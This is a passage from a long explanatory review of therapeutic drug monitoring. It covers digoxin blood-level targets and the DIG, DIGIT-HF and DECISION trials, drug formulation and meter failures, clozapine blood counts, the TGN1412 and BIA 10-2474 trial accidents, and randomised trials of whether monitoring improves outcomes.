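The blood level peaks one to three hours after a patient swallows a tablet, before much of the drug has moved into the heart muscle. A sample taken then gives too high a reading, which may lead a doctor to reduce a correct dose. Saad and colleagues recommend taking the sample at least six to eight hours after the last dose, and ideally just before the next one. The first test usually comes 7 to 10 days after treatment starts, when the drug has reached steady state.

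Even a correctly timed sample can understate digoxin's effect if the patient is short of potassium. Potassium and digoxin compete at the same pump, so when potassium falls, digoxin blocks more pumps even though its own level has not changed. Many people with heart failure are at risk because they take diuretics, which often make the kidneys lose potassium.

In the simplest model of this competition, a fall in potassium from 4.0 to 3.0 mmol/L has at most the same effect on the pumps as a one-third rise in digoxin, for example from 1.5 to 2.0 ng/mL. The danger to the patient can be greater, because low potassium also disturbs the heart's rhythm directly. Low magnesium and high calcium also make the heart more sensitive to digoxin, so doctors need to check these and kidney function as well as the drug level.

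### The DIG trial and its later analyses

The Digitalis Investigation Group (DIG) trial, published in 1997, tested whether digoxin prolongs life. Its 6,800 patients had weakened hearts with a regular rhythm and took either digoxin or a placebo on top of the standard drugs of the time. Saad and colleagues report that over an average of 37 months, 34.8% of the digoxin group and 35.1% of the placebo group died. But 26.8% of the digoxin group went into hospital with worsening heart failure, compared with 34.7% of the placebo group.

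Digoxin reduced hospital admissions but not deaths, and it looked less attractive as better drugs arrived. American guidelines gave it their strongest recommendation in 2005 and a weaker one in 2009, and by 2022 listed it only as an option doctors might consider.

Meanwhile, Rathore and colleagues had gone back to the blood samples. In *Association of serum digoxin concentration and outcomes in patients with heart failure* (2003), they sorted men in the trial by their digoxin level one month after they started. The table shows how many in each group died, and the placebo figure comes from MDedge. The last column adjusts for other differences between the patients.

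| Group | Men | Died | Risk of death relative to placebo, adjusted (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 2,611 | 36.2% | 1 |
| 0.5–0.8 ng/mL | 572 | 29.9% | 0.80 (0.68–0.94) |
| 0.9–1.1 ng/mL | 322 | 38.8% | 0.89 (0.74–1.08) |
| 1.2 ng/mL or more | 277 | 48.0% | 1.16 (0.96–1.39) |

One reading is that digoxin prevents deaths at low blood levels and causes them at high ones, and that the two effects cancelled out in the trial as a whole. *Digoxin and reduction in mortality and hospitalization in heart failure* (Ahmed et al., 2006) extended the analysis to women and to patients whose hearts pumped more strongly. At levels of 0.5 to 0.9, the adjusted risk of death was 23% lower than on placebo. At 1.0 and above, digoxin had no apparent effect on deaths.

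By contrast, hospital admissions for heart failure were less likely than on placebo at both levels, by 38% at the lower levels and 32% at the higher ones, after adjustment. As one would expect on the flat part of a dose-response curve, higher levels seemed to add nothing to this benefit, which DIG had clearly established. This is a good argument for lower doses, even if the apparent effect on deaths turns out to be wrong.

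A third analysis, *Dose response characterization of the association of serum digoxin concentration with mortality* (2016), found that the risk of death rose by 25% for every extra 0.5 ng/mL and favoured an even narrower target of 0.5 to 0.7 ng/mL. But all three analyses used data from the same trial, so their agreement is much less convincing than agreement between three separate trials.

### Why failing kidneys confuse the comparison

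The kidneys remove about 70% of digoxin, so when they fail, the blood level rises even if the dose stays the same. People with heart failure whose kidneys are failing are also more likely to die, whatever drugs they take. A high digoxin level can therefore accompany a higher risk of death without causing it.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that digoxin has no effect on survival. Half of the patients have healthy kidneys, and 25% of them die during the trial. The other half have poor kidneys, and 45% die. On the same dose, the first half have a blood level of 0.7 and the second half 1.4. The placebo group contains both kinds of patient, so 35% of that group dies. Compared with placebo, digoxin then appears to prevent 10 deaths per 100 patients at low levels and to cause 10 per 100 at high levels.

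The real figures follow a similar pattern. The three digoxin groups in the table had a combined death rate of 36.6%, almost the same as the placebo group's. Randomisation made the digoxin group as a whole comparable with the placebo group, but it did not do so for the subgroup with low blood levels.

Statistical adjustment should remove some of this distortion. In Rathore's analysis, it removed much of the apparent harm at 1.2 and above, and the confidence interval for that range is consistent with no difference from placebo. It hardly changed the apparent benefit at 0.5 to 0.8, which is some evidence that the benefit is real. But adjustment can only account for what investigators measured, and a kidney test at the start of a trial does not show how a patient's kidney function changes over the next three years.

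*Relationship of serum digoxin concentration to mortality and morbidity in women* reports that only 1,578 of the 3,372 digoxin patients who survived the first four weeks had a blood level measured 6 to 30 hours after a dose.

A plausible mechanism supports the lower target. The American Academy of Family Physicians' *Lower Serum Digoxin Levels May Improve Mortality* reports Rathore's explanation that low levels mainly reduce the nerve and hormone activity that strains a failing heart, while higher levels do harm by making it contract harder. The DIG data do not test this explanation directly.

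The same problem is worse in studies of digoxin in atrial fibrillation. Several large analyses found more deaths among people taking the drug, but *Reconsidering Digoxin in Atrial Fibrillation* notes that doctors had tended to give it to sicker patients and that the studies lacked data on blood levels. Saad and colleagues report that the difference in deaths disappeared when other researchers matched similar patients within one of the same datasets.

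### Hospitals that kept the old range

Some laboratories kept using the old range for many years after the first analysis by blood level appeared in 2003. At Meritus Medical Center in Maryland, the official range was still 0.8 to 2.0 when Gona and colleagues reviewed its records for April 2019 to April 2022. They found 55 emergency visits by patients with a level of 2.0 or higher.

For 32 of these visits, the records included an earlier digoxin level, and in 13 cases it had been between 1.2 and 2.0. Those readings were normal by the hospital's own range, but a doctor using the newer range would have had a reason to lower the dose. The records don't show how many poisonings that would have prevented. In 58% of the visits, the patient had started another medicine beforehand, which may have raised the level.

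Some doctors also had a reason to accept high levels. A 1985 article said that slowing the heart in atrial fibrillation often required levels usually considered toxic, and guidelines discouraged routine blood tests for these patients. In 15 of the Meritus visits, doctors had started digoxin in hospital to control a fast, irregular heartbeat, and nobody had measured the level again until the patient returned with digoxin poisoning.

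### New trials at lower levels

Researchers have since run two placebo-controlled trials in heart failure that aimed for low levels from the start. DIGIT-HF, published in 2025, used digitoxin, a close relative of digoxin. The body clears digitoxin mainly through the liver, so kidney disease affects its level much less than it affects digoxin's. Bavendiek, Thomas and colleagues (2026), in *Digitoxin in heart failure with reduced ejection fraction according to atrial fibrillation*, describe a starting dose of 0.07 mg a day, which investigators changed to 0.05 or 0.1 mg if needed to reach 8 to 18 ng/mL. These levels are not comparable with digoxin's, because most digitoxin in the blood binds to proteins.

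The DECISION trial, published in 2026, tested digoxin itself at 43 Dutch sites, with a target blood level of 0.5 to 0.9 ng/mL. *Efficacy and safety of low-dose digoxin in patients with heart failure*, by van Veldhuisen, Rienstra and colleagues, reports that the organisers made up blood levels for the placebo patients because repeated dose changes could otherwise have revealed who was taking the real drug.

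A third trial, Dig-RHD, enrolled people in India with rheumatic heart disease. It had no common target blood level, and doctors chose the doses.

| Trial | Patients | Main outcome | Risk or rate relative to placebo (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DIGIT-HF | 1,212 | Death, or first hospital admission for heart failure | 0.82 (0.69–0.98) |
| DECISION | 1,001 | Cardiovascular deaths plus all episodes of worsening heart failure | 0.81 (0.61–1.07) |
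| Dig-RHD | 1,769 | Death, or new or worsening heart failure | 0.82 (0.70–0.97) |

In DIGIT-HF, 39.5% of the digitoxin group died or went into hospital with heart failure, compared with 44.1% of the placebo group. Serious adverse events occurred in 4.7% of patients on digitoxin and 2.8% of those on placebo, according to *Digitoxin in patients with heart failure and reduced ejection fraction*. Bavendiek and colleagues found a much larger reduction in deaths among the 330 patients with atrial fibrillation than among those without it. But they made that comparison after the trial had ended, and differences between subgroups often fail to reappear in later trials.

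DECISION's result was not statistically significant. The European Society of Cardiology (2026) reports 238 deaths and episodes of worsening heart failure among the 500 patients on digoxin, and 291 among the 501 on placebo. The estimated effect is close to that in DIGIT-HF, but the result is compatible with anything from a 39% reduction to a 7% increase in these events.

More than a fifth of the patients stopped taking their tablets for reasons other than death, which would have diluted any real effect. An analysis based on the treatment patients actually took found a 34% reduction. That figure deserves less weight than the main result, because people who keep taking their tablets tend to differ from those who stop.

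*Efficacy and Safety of Digitalis Glycosides in Heart Failure* (Damman, van Veldhuisen and colleagues, 2026) pooled DIG, DIGIT-HF and DECISION, which had 9,013 patients in total. Cardiovascular death or a first episode of worsening heart failure occurred in 41% of patients on digoxin or digitoxin and 45% of those on placebo. The whole difference came from worsening heart failure, which affected 26% of treated patients and 33% of those on placebo. Deaths from any cause were almost equal, at 32% and 33% respectively. The pooled trials therefore do not support the announcement by UMCG, the Groningen hospital whose cardiologists led the work, that low-dose digoxin reduces deaths.

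The pooled result is also weak evidence for the lower target. DIG supplied three quarters of the patients, and about half of the men in Rathore's digoxin groups had levels of 0.9 or higher. *“Cardiac glycosides”—quo vaditis?* estimates that DIG alone would have shown a reduction of about 15% in cardiovascular death or admission for heart failure, the same as the pooled figure. The newer trials did not show a clearly larger effect, as they might have if low levels were much better than the mixture of levels in DIG. However, the patients and their other drugs had changed a great deal since 1997, so the comparison is rough.

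None of these trials assigned patients to different target ranges, as Gelenberg's trial did for lithium. They show that a low level of digoxin or digitoxin prevents episodes of heart failure better than placebo does, but not that a level of 0.7 is better than 1.2. DIGIT-HF and DECISION also do not settle whether low levels reduce deaths, because their results are compatible with both the 23% reduction that Ahmed found at such levels and no reduction.

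A direct comparison of the two targets would need about 1,400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference if 30% of patients died at the lower target and 35% at the higher one. Investigators would also have to persuade doctors to aim for levels that many now consider harmful.

In Dig-RHD, patients usually took 0.125 or 0.25 mg a day, five days a week. Over about two years, 31.4% of the digoxin group died or had new or worsening heart failure, compared with 35.5% on placebo, which is one fewer such patient for every 24 treated. Deaths alone did not differ significantly. The American College of Cardiology's *Dig-RHD* (2026) puts toxicity at 1%, with no resulting deaths or hospital admissions.

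This was a good safety record given that the doctors were not all aiming for the same blood level, but the patients were 46 years old on average and the trial excluded people with poor kidney function. The record is less reassuring for a 78-year-old taking 10 other medicines, who would have been more typical of the Meritus poisonings.

### What happened when patients stopped

*Blinded withdrawal of randomized treatment with low-dose digoxin or placebo* (van der Meer, van Veldhuisen and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in the last six weeks of DECISION. It followed 288 patients who stopped digoxin and 299 who stopped placebo, after about three years of treatment. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew which treatment the patients had been taking. The median digoxin level before stopping was only 0.6 ng/mL.

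Ten patients who stopped digoxin had 14 hospital admissions or urgent visits for heart failure. Among those who stopped placebo, one patient was admitted for heart failure and another died of a cardiovascular cause. About one extra patient had such an event for every 36 who stopped digoxin. The estimated event rate was seven times higher after stopping digoxin than after stopping placebo, but with so few events the true ratio could be anywhere from 1.6 to 35.

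The average measurements also got worse. The table shows them for the digoxin group just before stopping and six weeks later, and for the placebo group at the later visit.

| Measurement | Digoxin group, before stopping | Digoxin group, six weeks later | Placebo group, six weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| NT-proBNP, the marker of strain on the heart (ng/L) | 900 | 1,023 | 1,185 |
| Heart rate (beats a minute) | 67.0 | 70.6 | 71.5 |
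| Upper blood pressure reading (mmHg) | 126.5 | 122.7 | 120.7 |
| Kidney filtration (mL/min/1.73 m²) | 56.2 | 54.0 | 53.4 |

On every measure, the digoxin group's results moved towards the placebo group's without passing them. This looks like the loss of a benefit, which would leave patients about where they would have been without the drug.

The hospital admissions are harder to explain in that way. In the 100 days before they stopped, the digoxin group had 5.7 events per 100 patient-years and the placebo group had 6.5. After stopping, the digoxin group's rate rose to 42.8, although the loss of digoxin's benefit alone should have raised it only to about the placebo group's rate.

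After three years on the drug, the heart may need time to adjust to its absence, which could make the weeks after stopping worse than if the patient had never taken it. Chance may also explain part of the gap, since each group had only about five events in the 100 days before stopping. The patients were also a selected group, since only 59% of the original participants took part, and they were younger and had healthier kidneys than the rest.

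Older trials, in which patients had higher blood levels of digoxin, also found that heart failure worsened after the drug was stopped. In the 1993 RADIANCE trial of 178 patients, heart failure was about six times as likely to worsen in those who switched to placebo as in those who stayed on digoxin. In PROVED, published the same year, 39% of patients who stopped digoxin got worse within 12 weeks, compared with 19% of those who continued.

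These results also affect how to read the placebo-controlled trials. A third of the patients in Dig-RHD and 3,365 of those in DIG were already taking digoxin when they enrolled, so for them assignment to placebo meant stopping the drug. Some of the apparent benefit of digoxin in those trials may therefore be the harm of withdrawing it, as in the early lithium trials.

For a patient who has been stable for years at 1.3 ng/mL, the revised range suggests a lower dose. The DECISION patients stopped the drug completely and at once, whereas a patient who goes from 1.3 to 0.8 keeps most of it. Ahmed's figures suggest that this patient would lose little protection against hospital admission. However, neither the withdrawal studies nor the placebo-controlled trials tested such a reduction, or compared gradual with sudden reductions. A doctor who lowers the dose therefore has reason to examine the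 patient again within a few weeks, even if the next blood test is well within the new range.

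## Harms that dose adjustment and blood tests miss

A patient on lithium can lose kidney function while every blood level is within the target range, and a patient on digoxin can be poisoned at a blood level that the laboratory reports as normal. In both cases the doctor at least knows how much of the drug the patient is taking, has a test that works, and can usually help by lowering the dose. Several well-documented accidents show that doctors cannot always count on these conditions.

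### A new filler in phenytoin capsules

In 1968 and 1969, Australians with epilepsy began to show signs of phenytoin poisoning. *Outbreak of anticonvulsant intoxication in an Australian city* (Tyrer, Eadie and colleagues, 1970) reports that all the affected patients studied in Brisbane took the same brand and 87% had blood levels above the therapeutic range. Lowering the dose relieved the symptoms in every case. The amount of phenytoin in the capsules had not changed, but several months earlier the manufacturer had replaced the filler, calcium sulphate, with lactose.

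The Brisbane group later found that almost a quarter of the phenytoin in the old capsules had become less soluble, and that patients did not absorb some of it. Doctors had set each patient's dose using capsules that delivered less than the label stated, so the new capsules raised the effective dose.

The liver removes phenytoin at close to its maximum rate, so absorbing more of each dose could have severe consequences. Suppose an average patient took 500 mg a day and absorbed three-quarters of it, or 375 mg, from the old capsules. The blood level would settle at 12 mg/L, near the bottom of the usual range. If the patient absorbed all 500 mg from the new capsules, the daily intake would equal the most the liver can remove, and the blood level would keep rising.

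The chemistry is still uncertain. Silva, Davies and Löbenberg (2018), in *Are Excipients Inert?*, confirmed that phenytoin sodium reacts with calcium sulphate in water, but found no reaction between the dry powders. They suggest that the old capsules may have absorbed moisture from the air. They also found that phenytoin sodium reacts with lactose, the new filler. These findings cast little doubt on the main explanation, because it rests on measurements in patients.

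A blood test would have revealed the problem in most of these patients, but doctors had no particular reason to test someone who had been well on the same dose for a long time. A similar accident happened in Israel, where doctors saw 15 cases of digoxin poisoning between October and December 1975 and almost none in the same months of 1974. According to *PHAR 4634*, a set of pharmacy course notes, a local manufacturer had changed its tablets to dissolve better and had not told doctors, and urine tests suggested that patients were absorbing about twice as much of the drug.

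At the time, manufacturers did not have to compare a new formulation with the old one in people. BEBAC's *A Short History of Bioequivalence* quotes Jerome Skelly recalling that in 1969 the FDA's leadership did not believe there was a problem. In 1971 the agency found one manufacturer mixing digoxin by rolling a drum across the floor. Its tablets contained from 10% to 156% of the intended amount. In 1975 the FDA proposed methods for measuring absorption in people, and in 1977 it adopted regulations.

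Those comparisons make a repeat of Brisbane unlikely, but they do not protect every patient. In July 2018 Pfizer announced a small change to its phenytoin capsules in New Zealand, where 3,855 people were taking the 100 mg size. The new capsules had passed the comparison with the old ones, and the company recommended a blood test 7 to 10 days after the switch. Medsafe's *Phenytoin (Dilantin) capsules formulation change* (2019) describes three patients who still had seizures, after long periods without any. All three had low phenytoin levels.

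One of the three had a seizure before the test was due, and another had declined testing. The third had a low blood level on day 4 and received a higher dose, but still had a prolonged, life-threatening seizure. Seizures sometimes return by chance, so three reports can't establish that the new capsules caused them, but they do show that a planned test can come too late. In *Antiepileptic drugs*, Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, advises doctors to keep each phenytoin patient on one manufacturer's product, even if another has passed the comparison.

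### A clotting meter that read too low

The INRatio was a portable meter that measured the INR from a drop of blood, and in some patients it read too low. Suppose a patient on warfarin has a true INR of 2.6, in the middle of the target range, but the meter shows 1.8. Under the usual dosing rule, the doctor would raise the weekly dose by 10%. If the true INR then rose to 3.5 and the meter showed 2.6, the doctor would leave the patient on too high a dose. More frequent tests with the same meter would not help, as with the insensitive reagents of the 1960s.

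In December 2014 the manufacturer, Alere, warned that the meter could give falsely low readings in people with certain conditions and should not be used on them. A pathologist quoted by Lusky (2017) thought the cause might be fibrinogen, a clotting protein that often rises during acute illness. By December 2015, Public Citizen had counted 1,445 injury reports and almost 10,000 malfunction reports connected with the meter (*Letter to FDA on Serious Problems With INRatio Measuring Device*, 2015). Such reports do not prove the meter caused the injuries. In July 2016, after discussions with the FDA, Alere agreed to withdraw the meter.

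By then the fault had also raised doubts about ROCKET AF, a major trial that compared rivaroxaban with warfarin in more than 14,000 people with atrial fibrillation between 2006 and 2010. The trial provided the main evidence for rivaroxaban's approval in the United States. Investigators used the INRatio to adjust warfarin doses. According to the EMA, the trial's organisers bought more than 3,000 of the meters so that doctors could check the INR without learning which drug a patient was taking.

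If low readings led doctors to give too much warfarin, the extra bleeding in the warfarin group would have made rivaroxaban look safer. The extra warfarin might also have prevented some strokes, which would have made rivaroxaban look less effective. The investigators said they did not learn of the warning until October 2015, according to TCTMD's *FDA*, so nobody had examined either possibility when doctors began prescribing rivaroxaban.

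The investigators published a reanalysis in February 2016 comparing patients who had one of the conditions named in the warning with the whole trial population. Healio (2016) reports that the results were consistent, and the investigators concluded that the meter had not affected the trial's findings.

This check would work well if the meter failed only in patients with those conditions, but it could miss the error if the meter also read low in many other patients, because both groups would then contain it. Testing the same patients' blood in a laboratory is a more direct check. The FDA (2016) announced in October that its own analyses had also found no effect on the trial's results. The trial's conclusion therefore probably stands, but doctors had relied on it for about four years before anyone checked whether the meter's errors had affected it.

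The problem continued after one meter was withdrawn, and in 2018 Roche recalled more than 1.1 million packages of test strips for another widely used meter, the CoaguChek. The FDA told patients with affected strips to have blood drawn from a vein and tested in a laboratory, or to use a different meter. An occasional laboratory test can reveal a meter that always reads low, but if the patient is well that day, it may miss one that reads low only during illness.

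### Clozapine and white blood cells

Clozapine helps some people with severe schizophrenia who have not improved on other drugs. In a small number of patients it destroys most of the neutrophils, the white blood cells that fight bacteria, and an ordinary infection can then be fatal. In 1975 Finnish doctors reported eight such deaths. The FDA approved the drug in 1989 and made blood counts compulsory. In 1993 José Alvir and colleagues reported that 73 of the first 11,555 American patients had developed severe neutrophil loss and that two of them had died.

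Titrating clozapine helps prevent some of its harms. Doctors start with 12.5 mg once or twice a day because a large first dose can make blood pressure drop and cause fainting. High doses also make seizures more likely. But the US prescribing information describes the loss of neutrophils as not dose-dependent. A susceptible patient can lose these cells on an ordinary dose, and neither a low starting dose nor a clozapine blood level identifies that patient beforehand.

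Unlike a lithium or digoxin level, a neutrophil count during clozapine treatment detects the harm itself at an early stage. If the count falls too far, the doctor stops the drug instead of looking for a better dose. The usual American schedule is a test every week for six months, every two weeks for the next six, and every month after that. Alvir's group estimated that 0.8% of patients develop agranulocytosis, the severe form of neutrophil loss, within a year. At that rate, the schedule requires about 5,000 tests across all patients in the first year for each case that occurs.

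Until 2025 the United States enforced these tests through a programme in which prescribers, pharmacies and patients all had to enrol. Pharmacies could dispense clozapine only if the patient's blood count had been reported. The FDA stopped expecting participation on 24 February 2025 and formally removed the programme on 13 June.

The FDA (2025) still describes the risk as greatest in the first 18 weeks and never zero. However, the agency concluded that prescribers now understood the danger much better than in 1989, and that the warnings in the prescribing information were enough. Patients had also told its advisers that the programme's requirements sometimes kept them from getting the drug. Going without it can be dangerous too, because clozapine is for severely ill people who have few alternatives.

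The FDA still recommends the same blood counts for clozapine, but pharmacies no longer have to see the result before dispensing it. Whether the change is safe depends largely on how many doctors keep testing. Most long-term patients in the British lithium audit had too few tests on record, which gives some reason for concern. But psychiatrists may be more careful with clozapine because its danger is better known and comes early in treatment.

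Neutrophil counts also miss other harms of clozapine, such as myocarditis, an inflammation of the heart muscle that can occur in a patient with a normal count. ASCP, a society of psychopharmacologists, reminds prescribers of the myocarditis risk in its statement on the end of the programme.

### TGN1412 and the choice of a first dose

On 13 March 2006, eight healthy men took part in the first human trial of TGN1412 at Northwick Park Hospital in London. The drug was an antibody that directly activated T cells, which help to control the immune system. Its developer, TeGenero, hoped to treat leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis with it. Six men received the drug and two received a placebo.

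*Cytokine storm in a phase 1 trial* describes six men who received a drug at 0.1 mg per kilogram of body weight, one five-hundredth of the 50 mg per kilogram that monkeys had tolerated. Within 90 minutes all six had a severe inflammatory reaction, with headache, nausea and falling blood pressure. Within 12 to 16 hours they were critically ill. All six survived after intensive care.

The dose looked tiny next to what monkeys could tolerate, but not next to the number of receptors it could reach in a person. A man weighing 70 kg received 7 mg. Spread through about 2.5 litres of plasma, the liquid part of the blood, this gives a concentration of roughly 19 nanomoles per litre. In laboratory tests, the antibody occupied half of its receptors at about 1.9. The share occupied is therefore

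19 ÷ (19 + 1.9) = 91%

The starting dose was low by one measure but close to the dose for maximum effect by another. A dose about one-ninetieth as large would have occupied only 10% of the men's receptors.

The animal tests gave false reassurance because the monkeys' T cells did not respond as human T cells do. Early laboratory tests on human blood also failed to reproduce the reaction. According to Mayor's *Researchers refine in vitro test*, researchers developed a test that could have predicted the reaction, but only after they had learned from the accident what to look for.

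Waiting a few hours after dosing the first volunteer would probably have spared the other five, without anyone having to understand the mechanism. The men received the drug about ten minutes apart, so all six had been given it before the first became clearly ill. A British inquiry led by Gordon Duff published 22 recommendations in December 2006. Outsourcing-Pharma's *Northwick trial tragedy* (2007) reports that the inquiry found the investigators should have dosed the men one at a time, with a period of observation after each.

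European guidance adopted in 2007 made this a standard precaution for high-risk drugs. It also told developers to estimate the lowest dose likely to have any effect in people, and to consider it alongside the dose that animals tolerate. For a drug like TGN1412, this would have led to a far lower first dose.

### BIA 10-2474 and the false comfort of earlier doses

The second accident involved BIA 10-2474, a drug made by the Portuguese company Bial. It blocked FAAH, an enzyme that breaks down some of the body's own cannabis-like molecules. The French company Biotrial tested it on healthy volunteers in Rennes. Some groups first took single doses of up to 100 mg. Other groups then took a daily dose for ten days, with the first group taking 2.5 mg and later groups taking 5, 10 and 20 mg. No serious harm appeared at any of these doses, and in January 2016 six volunteers began taking 50 mg a day.

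On 10 January, after his fifth dose, one of the six went into hospital, and by the next morning he was in a coma. CenterWatch's *Disclosures bring continued focus to Bial trial* reports that Biotrial did not at first think the drug could be responsible. At 8 a.m. on 11 January, before his brain scan results were available, staff gave the other five their sixth dose. The companies stopped the trial later that day. The first man died, and four of the others had brain damage, according to Medical Xpress' *Experts blame 'toxic' drug for deadly French medical trial* (2016).

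In all, 84 volunteers had received the drug, and the harm occurred in only one of 14 groups. Nobody outside that group had taken as much in total, so the trial was not necessarily very unlucky. Ten doses of 20 mg come to 200 mg, whereas the first man became ill after 250 mg and the others in his group had taken 300 mg. The lack of serious harm in the other 78 volunteers was good evidence about the amounts they took but weak evidence about the next step up, because a sharp threshold could lie just above the highest amount tested without any sign of it at smaller doses.

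An expert committee set up by the French medicines regulator, ANSM (2016), thought the drug itself was probably toxic. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin, the committee pointed to the drug's tendency to act on targets other than FAAH and its probable gradual build-up in the brain. The exact mechanism remained uncertain. If the drug did build up in the brain, single doses would have revealed little about the danger, and a blood sample might not have shown how much had accumulated.

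The committee estimated that the trial's last daily dose, 50 mg, was 10 to 40 times the dose needed to block FAAH completely. Once FAAH was fully blocked, a larger dose could not strengthen the intended effect but could still act on other targets. Each earlier step had doubled the daily dose, but the last raised it to two and a half times the previous one.

### What changed after Rennes

The European Medicines Agency revised its guidance in 2017, and the new version took effect in February 2018. It covers repeated doses as well as the first one. Investigators have to review the results from one group before starting the next, and decide in advance which reactions will make them stop. They should also set a maximum dose that takes into account the point at which the drug's target is fully blocked or activated. In each new group, one volunteer should normally receive the drug before the rest,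 with enough time in between to observe any reaction.

The time needed between the first volunteer and the others depends on the drug. A few hours would have been enough for TGN1412. A one-day gap would not have protected anyone in Rennes, where the first symptoms appeared on the fifth day of dosing. The first volunteer there would have had to take the drug for at least five days before the others began. A full ten-day lead in each of the five groups that took repeated doses would have added about 50 days to the trial. That delay seems reasonable when the volunteers are healthy and have no medical benefit to gain from the drug.

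A clear stopping rule could have helped even without such a long lead. If one volunteer's admission to hospital had automatically suspended dosing, the other five would not have received a sixth dose. They had already taken 250 mg each, so nobody knows how much of their injury this would have prevented. But Biotrial's staff would not have had to decide overnight whether the drug was the cause.

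## Trials of whether monitoring improves outcomes

Monitoring can fail to improve outcomes even when the test is accurate, the tablets contain what the label states and nobody makes a mistake. In most of the randomised trials that compared treatment with and without blood-level monitoring, patients in both groups did about equally well. But few of these trials involved drugs with a narrow safety margin, and in some of them monitoring barely changed the doses.

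### Reaching a target and improving health

The case for monitoring abiraterone, a prostate cancer drug, is promising but incomplete. *Therapeutic drug monitoring of oral targeted antineoplastic drugs* (Mueller-Schoell, Groenland and colleagues, 2020) describes a study of 61 men in which cancer took longer to progress in those with a trough level of at least 8.4 ng/mL (12.2 months, compared with 7.4). In another study, 20 of 32 men had at least one reading below that level on the standard dose. When the men took the drug with a light meal or snack, 28 of the 32 had an adequate level.

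The blood level predicts how long the drug keeps working, and doctors can raise the level cheaply, but raising it may not delay the cancer's progression. Some men may have had low levels because they were missing tablets or were too ill to eat much, and their cancer might have progressed just as fast at a higher level. To find out, investigators would have to randomly assign men to treatment with or without monitoring and compare their outcomes.

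Mueller-Schoell and colleagues allow for this in their grading. They recommend monitoring a cancer drug once researchers have found a target level and shown that doctors can dose to it, but recommend it strongly only if randomised trials have found a benefit. SBU, a Swedish agency that assesses medical methods, made a similar distinction in *Therapeutic drug monitoring in epilepsy treatment* (1998). It considered dosing to a target level well documented, but rated the evidence that patients benefit as poor.

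Even if being in range does help, the effect on a whole group of patients may be small, because monitoring changes the level of only some of them. Roughly,

improvement in the group = extra share of patients brought into range × improvement in each of those patients

Suppose 75% of patients are in range without monitoring and 92% with it, and being in range raises a patient's chance of doing well by 20 percentage points. Monitoring would then raise the share of patients who do well by 0.17 × 20, or 3.4 percentage points. If about 60% of patients do well without monitoring, a trial would need roughly 3,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference.

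### Epilepsy drugs

*A multicenter randomized controlled trial on the clinical impact of therapeutic drug monitoring* (2000) reports an Italian trial of 180 people with newly diagnosed epilepsy. Doctors adjusted doses to keep blood levels within a target range in one group, and according to seizures and side effects in the other. Over the first six months, 8% of the monitored patients had an average level outside the range, compared with 25% of the others. Yet 60% of the monitored group and 61% of the other group went 12 months without a seizure, and side effects were about equally common.

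A trial of that size could reliably detect only a difference of about 20 points or more. Cochrane's *Therapeutic monitoring of antiepileptic drugs for epilepsy* found no other eligible trial and concluded that the evidence neither showed nor ruled out a benefit. Few patients in the trial took phenytoin, the drug for which blood levels are most likely to be useful, but many took carbamazepine, which the FDA also counts as a narrow-margin drug.

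Most of the patients outside the range were below it, and *Monitoring Antiepileptic Drugs* points out that such levels control seizures in many people. Raising the dose for those people would bring their blood levels into range without helping them.

A German trial that Walter Fröscher and colleagues published in 1981 also found no significant difference. It randomly assigned 127 patients to doctors who either saw or did not see their blood levels. Despite these results, a 2008 international position paper supported routine monitoring on the basis of clinical experience and non-randomised studies, according to AAFP's *Usefulness of Measuring Antiepileptic Medication Blood Levels in Patients with Epilepsy*.

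Aícua-Rapún, André and colleagues in Lausanne later tested monitoring of newer epilepsy drugs such as lamotrigine and levetiracetam, most of which have wider safety margins. Their trial, reported in *Therapeutic drug monitoring newer antiepileptic drugs*, enrolled 151 adults. In one group, doctors received the blood level after every visit. In the other, they received it only if treatment failed, for example because the patient had repeated seizures or had to stop the drug. After a year, treatment had not failed in 58% of the first group and 53% of the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

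Doctors made almost the same number of dose changes in the two groups, 43 and 38, so the blood levels seem to have had little influence on dosing. Levels were also no lower in patients whose seizures continued despite treatment. Aícua-Rapún and colleagues take this as a sign that the levels of these drugs predict their effects poorly. That may be right, but doctors tend to raise the dose of patients who keep having seizures, and this could hide a benefit of higher levels, as it can in the records of lithium patients.

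Monitoring looked more promising in pregnancy, when the body often removes epilepsy drugs faster. The British trial *AntiEpileptic drug Monitoring in PREgnancy (EMPiRE)* (2018) randomised 263 women whose drug levels had fallen by at least a quarter. Doctors saw monthly blood levels for one group and went by symptoms alone for the other. The rate of first seizures was 18% lower with monitoring, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 20% higher. Babies in the monitored group had more lamotrigine or levetiracetam in their cord blood. The trial found no harm from this, but the higher exposure is a reason not to raise the dose just to restore an earlier level.

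### Antibiotics in intensive care

Severe infection changes how widely an antibiotic spreads through the body and how fast the body removes it, so a standard dose can produce very different blood levels. *Efficacy of therapeutic drug monitoring-based antibiotic regimen in critically ill patients* (Takahashi, Kondo and colleagues, 2023) pooled five randomised trials with 1,011 patients. Within 28 days, 26.9% of the monitored patients and 28.3% of the others died, a risk ratio of 0.94 (95% confidence interval 0.77 to 1.14). The result is compatible with anything from 65 fewer deaths per 1,000 patients to 42 more.

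Monitoring did not clearly bring more patients to the target either. On the third day, 53% of monitored patients had reached it, compared with 43% of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trials therefore provide little evidence about whether reaching the target saves lives. If reaching it cut a patient's risk of death by 10 percentage points, bringing another 10 in every 100 patients to the target would prevent only about one death. The blood results may also have come too late to matter, since the first hours of treatment are often the most important.

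Four of the five trials included beta-lactams, the penicillin family of antibiotics, which have a wide safety margin. The only trial devoted to a narrow-margin group had more encouraging results. Its 81 patients, in Israel, were taking aminoglycosides, which can damage the kidneys and hearing at levels not far above those needed to treat an infection. Kidney damage occurred in 2 of the 43 monitored patients and 8 of the other 38. But the investigators assigned patients by the last digit of their identity number, so staff could know which group a patient would join before deciding whether to enrol them.

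### Fluorouracil and infliximab

Fluorouracil, a chemotherapy drug, has a narrow safety margin, and oncologists usually base its dose on the patient's body surface area. Body surface area is a poor guide to the blood level, because people differ widely in the enzyme that breaks the drug down. In 2008 Erick Gamelin and colleagues in France published a trial of 208 people with advanced bowel cancer. Half received the standard dose of 1,500 mg per square metre each week. For the others, doctors adjusted the dose weekly until the blood level was in the target range.

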